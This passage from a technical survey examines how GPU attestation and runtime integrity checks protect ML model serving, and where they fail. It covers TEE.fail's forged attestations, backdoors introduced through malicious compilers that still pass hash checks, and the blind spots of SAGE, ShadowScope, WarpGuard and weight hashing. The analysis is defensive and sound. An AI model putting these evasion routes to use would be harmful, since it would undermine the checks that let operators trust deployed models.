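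Gu and colleagues traced the GPU's side of attestation on an H100. Nvidia puts a unique secret key into every GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to create a second key for signing its statements, so different firmware would give a different signing key. A verifier inside the virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also uses an Nvidia online service to check whether any certificate has been revoked.

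The GPU's statement contains 64 separate records instead of one chained value. Each holds the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the statement, downloads Nvidia's approved hashes for those versions and compares them with the records. If they match, the customer can let the GPU start work.

From then on, the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt or sign the data they exchange. An operator who intercepts a GPU kernel on its way to the GPU should not be able to change it unnoticed. This blocks some insider tampering through the host's operating system or management controller.

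Gu's team found gaps in this protection. Parts of the messages between the driver and the GPU System Processor were unencrypted, which could let an attacker on the host reorder, repeat or drop some commands. With confidential mode on, the host could still read non-zero values at 1,042 of about 4.2 million control addresses on the GPU, and Nvidia has not documented what most of these addresses do. The team could not assess the path that carries CUDA work, including GPU kernels, to the GPU, because Nvidia's software for it is closed. The team reported its findings to Nvidia.

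The H100 also leaves its memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the Blackwell generation encrypts both.

Slowness is no longer a strong argument against confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). With well-chosen settings, inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput. Training lost 10% to 13%, because the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent each other. Poor settings could cause a loss of 30% to 40%, partly because each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

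They also found that confidential mode makes some GPU timings unreliable, because Nvidia restricts precise timers to stop them from leaking information. A compiler that chooses GPU kernels by timing them might therefore choose different ones in confidential mode, and those kernels might round results differently. Anyone comparing a confidential run with an ordinary one should allow for this.

### Approved code can still be malicious

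Attestation identifies the code that a machine has loaded, but it does not show that the code is correct. Let A be the verifier's list of approved hashes. The verifier accepts a machine that has loaded program b if

H(b) ∈ A

This test does not depend on what b does. Suppose a company compiles its model with a malicious compiler like the one in ImpNet and gets a program b′ that contains a backdoor. If the company adds H(b′) to the list, every machine that runs b′ will pass, and a machine that runs a version without the backdoor will fail.

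Approving a hash is only as safe as the checks made beforehand. If several people rebuild a compiler from reviewed source and get the same binary, they have good reason to approve its hash. Attestation can then show that a remote machine is using that binary, which the rebuilds alone cannot show.

A compiled model is harder to approve in this way. PyTorch's compiler can generate GPU kernels while a program runs, so their hashes do not exist when the machine starts. A customer can approve the compiler and the model file instead, but then has to trust whatever the compiler produces. The compiled model can have an active backdoor even when every hash is correct. Chen and colleagues showed that even an official compiler can activate a backdoor that an attacker has prepared in the weights.

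Measurements also become outdated. If an attacker changes a library's code in GPU memory after start-up, as GPUBreach made possible on some cards, the recorded measurements stay the same and the machine can keep signing them. The verifier's random number proves that the signature is recent, but the measurement may be much older.

### Who approves closed firmware?

Customers can rebuild open-source software and make their own list of approved hashes. Nvidia supplies the list for the GPU's firmware, and it also writes the firmware, certifies the signing keys and runs the service that revokes certificates.

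Comparing a GPU's firmware hash with Nvidia's list helps detect whether a cloud operator or an intruder has loaded different firmware. It does not help if the tampering happened inside Nvidia, because the company would compute the approved hash from the tampered version. SolarWinds' customers had the same problem, because the company had signed the tampered updates.

The verifier also looks up the approved hashes for whichever firmware version the GPU reports. Outdated firmware could therefore pass, as it can with signature checks, unless Nvidia has withdrawn the hashes for that version or the customer requires a newer one.

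Closed libraries such as cuBLAS pose the same problem, because customers can approve only the hash of the copy Nvidia gave them. An independent auditor of the kind Wheeler suggests could publish a separate list of hashes for the firmware and libraries. A verifier could then require each hash to match both lists, so that one company's mistake or dishonesty would not be enough to get tampered code accepted. No auditor appears to publish such a list today.

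### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server forge the CPU's attestations. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* mentions training proprietary AI models as one use of the affected technology.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues summarise the results in *Poster: TEE.fail*. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had priced a similar attack at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, and could use them to sign statements for unprotected software. They also extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on one of AMD's newest server processors.

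The team presented a genuine statement from a GPU in another computer as if it were their own, so they did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without protection. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers' explanation that Nvidia's system relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. Once the CPU's statement is false, the customer has no reliable evidence of which GPU is doing the work.

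The team did not change any model's answers, but an operator who forged these statements could alter a driver, library or compiled model while the customer's verifier reported no problem.

Intel and AMD replied that their products do not claim to resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6, and maintains that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

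This position is reasonable for servers in a guarded data centre, where outsiders would have trouble reaching the hardware. It is much less reassuring for customers who want protection from the data centre's owner. It also fits badly with Nvidia's design, which protects the CPU-GPU link against physical interception but depends on a CPU whose maker offers no protection against someone who attaches equipment to its memory.

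According to the 2026 poster, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Several blockchain projects are instead changing how they use attestation. They are introducing checks that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or are accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. A statement forged with a key from any other processor would then fail. But customers still have to trust whoever confirms the location, and attestation was supposed to reduce the need for such trust.

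### Checking GPU code before it runs

Nvidia's attestation statements do not cover the GPU kernels that do a model's arithmetic. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check a kernel on an A100, a GPU without confidential mode.

Their system first loads a small checking program onto the GPU. The program computes a checksum of its own code, starting from random numbers that the verifier has just chosen. It keeps the whole GPU busy and runs about as fast as the hardware allows, so extra instructions should make it late. If the right answer arrives on time, the verifier concludes that the checking program is genuine. That program then hashes the user's GPU kernel together with another random number r,

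h = H(r ‖ code)

and starts the kernel if the verifier accepts h.

The timing has to be very precise. In the main test, the checksum took an average of 0.4941 seconds, and the verifier would have rejected anything above 0.4964. One added instruction, repeated 100,000 times, raised the average to 0.4977. A GPU that had not been tampered with would fail about once in 200 attempts and have to repeat the test.

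SAGE can detect whether someone altered a GPU kernel before launch. The process delays the launch but doesn't slow the kernel itself. The GPU's part took about 3.5 times as long as multiplying two 6,400 × 6,400 matrices, and in the practical versions the CPU needed between 10 and 102 seconds to compute the expected checksum. The user also has to repeat the process before running another kernel, which would be a heavy burden when running a language model, because it uses many different kernels.

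The system does not detect changes made after the kernel starts. It also trusts the GPU driver and Nvidia's CUDA runtime, two of the layers that a defender might want to check. The verifier runs in SGX, an older Intel trusted execution environment whose attestation TEE.fail also broke. Ivanov and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the processor from their threat model.

### Watching GPU code as it runs

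A GPU counts events such as executed instructions and memory reads to help programmers find out why code is slow. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses these counts to look for tampering. It records a trusted run, divides the recording into segments, usually one per GPU kernel, and compares later runs with it. It raises an alarm only after four mismatches in a row, because the counts vary even between runs without tampering.

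The team tested four kinds of attack on two GPUs:

| Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting a GPU kernel to other code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping parts of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing the GPU's memory | 100% | 4% |

The test of skipped layers is the closest to the tampering that would worry a model's owner, and the system did well on it. In the Rowhammer test, the system detected the unusual memory traffic that hammering causes, which is a useful warning, but it did not check for the flipped bits. A model with a changed weight would execute the same instructions and read the same amount of memory as before.

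The false alarms would be a serious problem in a busy service, where a 4% rate would produce about 400 of them in 10,000 honest runs. Short GPU kernels are especially difficult because the GPU reports its counts too slowly. On one sorting program, the system caught 87% of attacks but raised false alarms on 25% of honest runs. Other programs on the same GPU also disturb the counts.

Almusaddar and colleagues propose adding faster counters and a checking circuit to the GPU. In a simulation, this slowed programs by 4.6% on average and 9.2% in the worst case. No such GPU exists, and the simulation modelled an old, small design. The software version runs on real GPUs, but its slowdown is harder to judge because the team gives no single figure for it.

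The system trusts the counters and the recording. If the library already contained a backdoor when someone made the recording, the system would treat the backdoor's activity as normal. The software version also conflicts with confidential computing because it reads the counters through Nvidia's profiling interface. Asad and Grunseid found that tracing through this interface turns off in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data. Customers may therefore have to choose between protecting their workloads from the operator and monitoring the GPU this closely.

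*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) records the route a program takes through its code. Before deployment, it maps the permitted jumps within each GPU kernel. During a run, added code records which parts of the kernel execute, and a verifier checks the sequence against the map. It also records which kernel the CPU launched, from which point in the program and with how many threads. This could reveal that an attacker has replaced one genuine kernel with another, which a simple list of approved hashes would miss.

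A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording every thread would produce far too much data. But threads run in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard makes one record per group, and makes separate records only when the group's threads take different paths through the code.

In a test on a small Nvidia computer for robots, the researchers diverted a kernel into a function that added 10 instead of 1. Both functions were genuine parts of the program, so a hash check would have passed. WarpGuard detected the jump because it was not on the map.

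The detailed version made inference 15.5 to 120 times slower on eight models for tasks such as recognising objects. A simpler version, which recorded only the functions a kernel entered, made it 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. Even the simpler version would be too slow for most commercial services, although the researchers call the overhead moderate. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. On CPUs, hardware tracing has reduced the overhead of similar checks to less than 5%. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, recommend adding comparable hardware to GPUs.

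WarpGuard depends on the operating system, the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime being uncompromised. It does not cover code that an attacker injects into GPU memory, or changes to data that leave the program's control flow unchanged. It also cannot map kernels that a compiler generates at run time, as PyTorch's compiler often does. In the prototype, the launch records still have to be checked by hand, and the GPU keeps its records in memory that a compromised kernel might be able to overwrite.

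### Rechecking the weights

Checking the weights in GPU memory is simpler, because they shouldn't change during inference. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, proposes hashing them on the GPU. The framework divides the model into chunks and combines their hashes in a Merkle tree, so it can handle a model larger than the GPU's memory and recheck only the parts a developer has changed.

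Intel's researchers say that this cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and that is plausible. The connection between the CPU and the GPU can carry about 32 GB per second, so loading the model takes at least three seconds anyway. Once the weights are in a fast GPU's memory, which can supply up to 3 TB per second, reading them again could take as little as 0.03 seconds. Hashing would take more time, but a service could still repeat the check regularly.

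Even regular checks would miss an error that appeared and disappeared between them. The verifier also needs the right reference hash. Software often converts weights to another number format or rearranges them for a particular chip, and the resulting copy won't match the publisher's hash even if nobody has tampered with it.

Like Sentry's check, this one depends on the GPU's own driver and firmware. A malicious driver could give the hashing program a clean copy of the weights and the model an altered one. The researchers want the hardware to attest to the hashing program as well, but that requires TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends a confidential virtual machine to a GPU. They list TDX Connect as a future capability.

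The four methods would reveal quite different kinds of tampering:

| Tampering | SAGE | ShadowScope | WarpGuard | Hashing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel altered before launch | Yes | If its activity changes enough | Yes | No |
| GPU kernel altered after launch | No | If its activity changes enough | If it leaves the permitted routes | No |
| Weights altered in GPU memory | No | No, though it may notice hammering | No | Yes, at the next check |
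| Malicious GPU driver | No | No | No | No |
| Backdoor added by a malicious compiler | No | No | No | No |

The last row assumes that the defender takes the approved hash, the recording or the map from the program that the malicious compiler produced, so each would include the backdoor. The defender could avoid this by making the references with an independently rebuilt copy of the same compiler, if that compiler produces the same program every time. An unrelated compiler would not work, because its GPU kernels would differ from the originals even if neither compiler was malicious.
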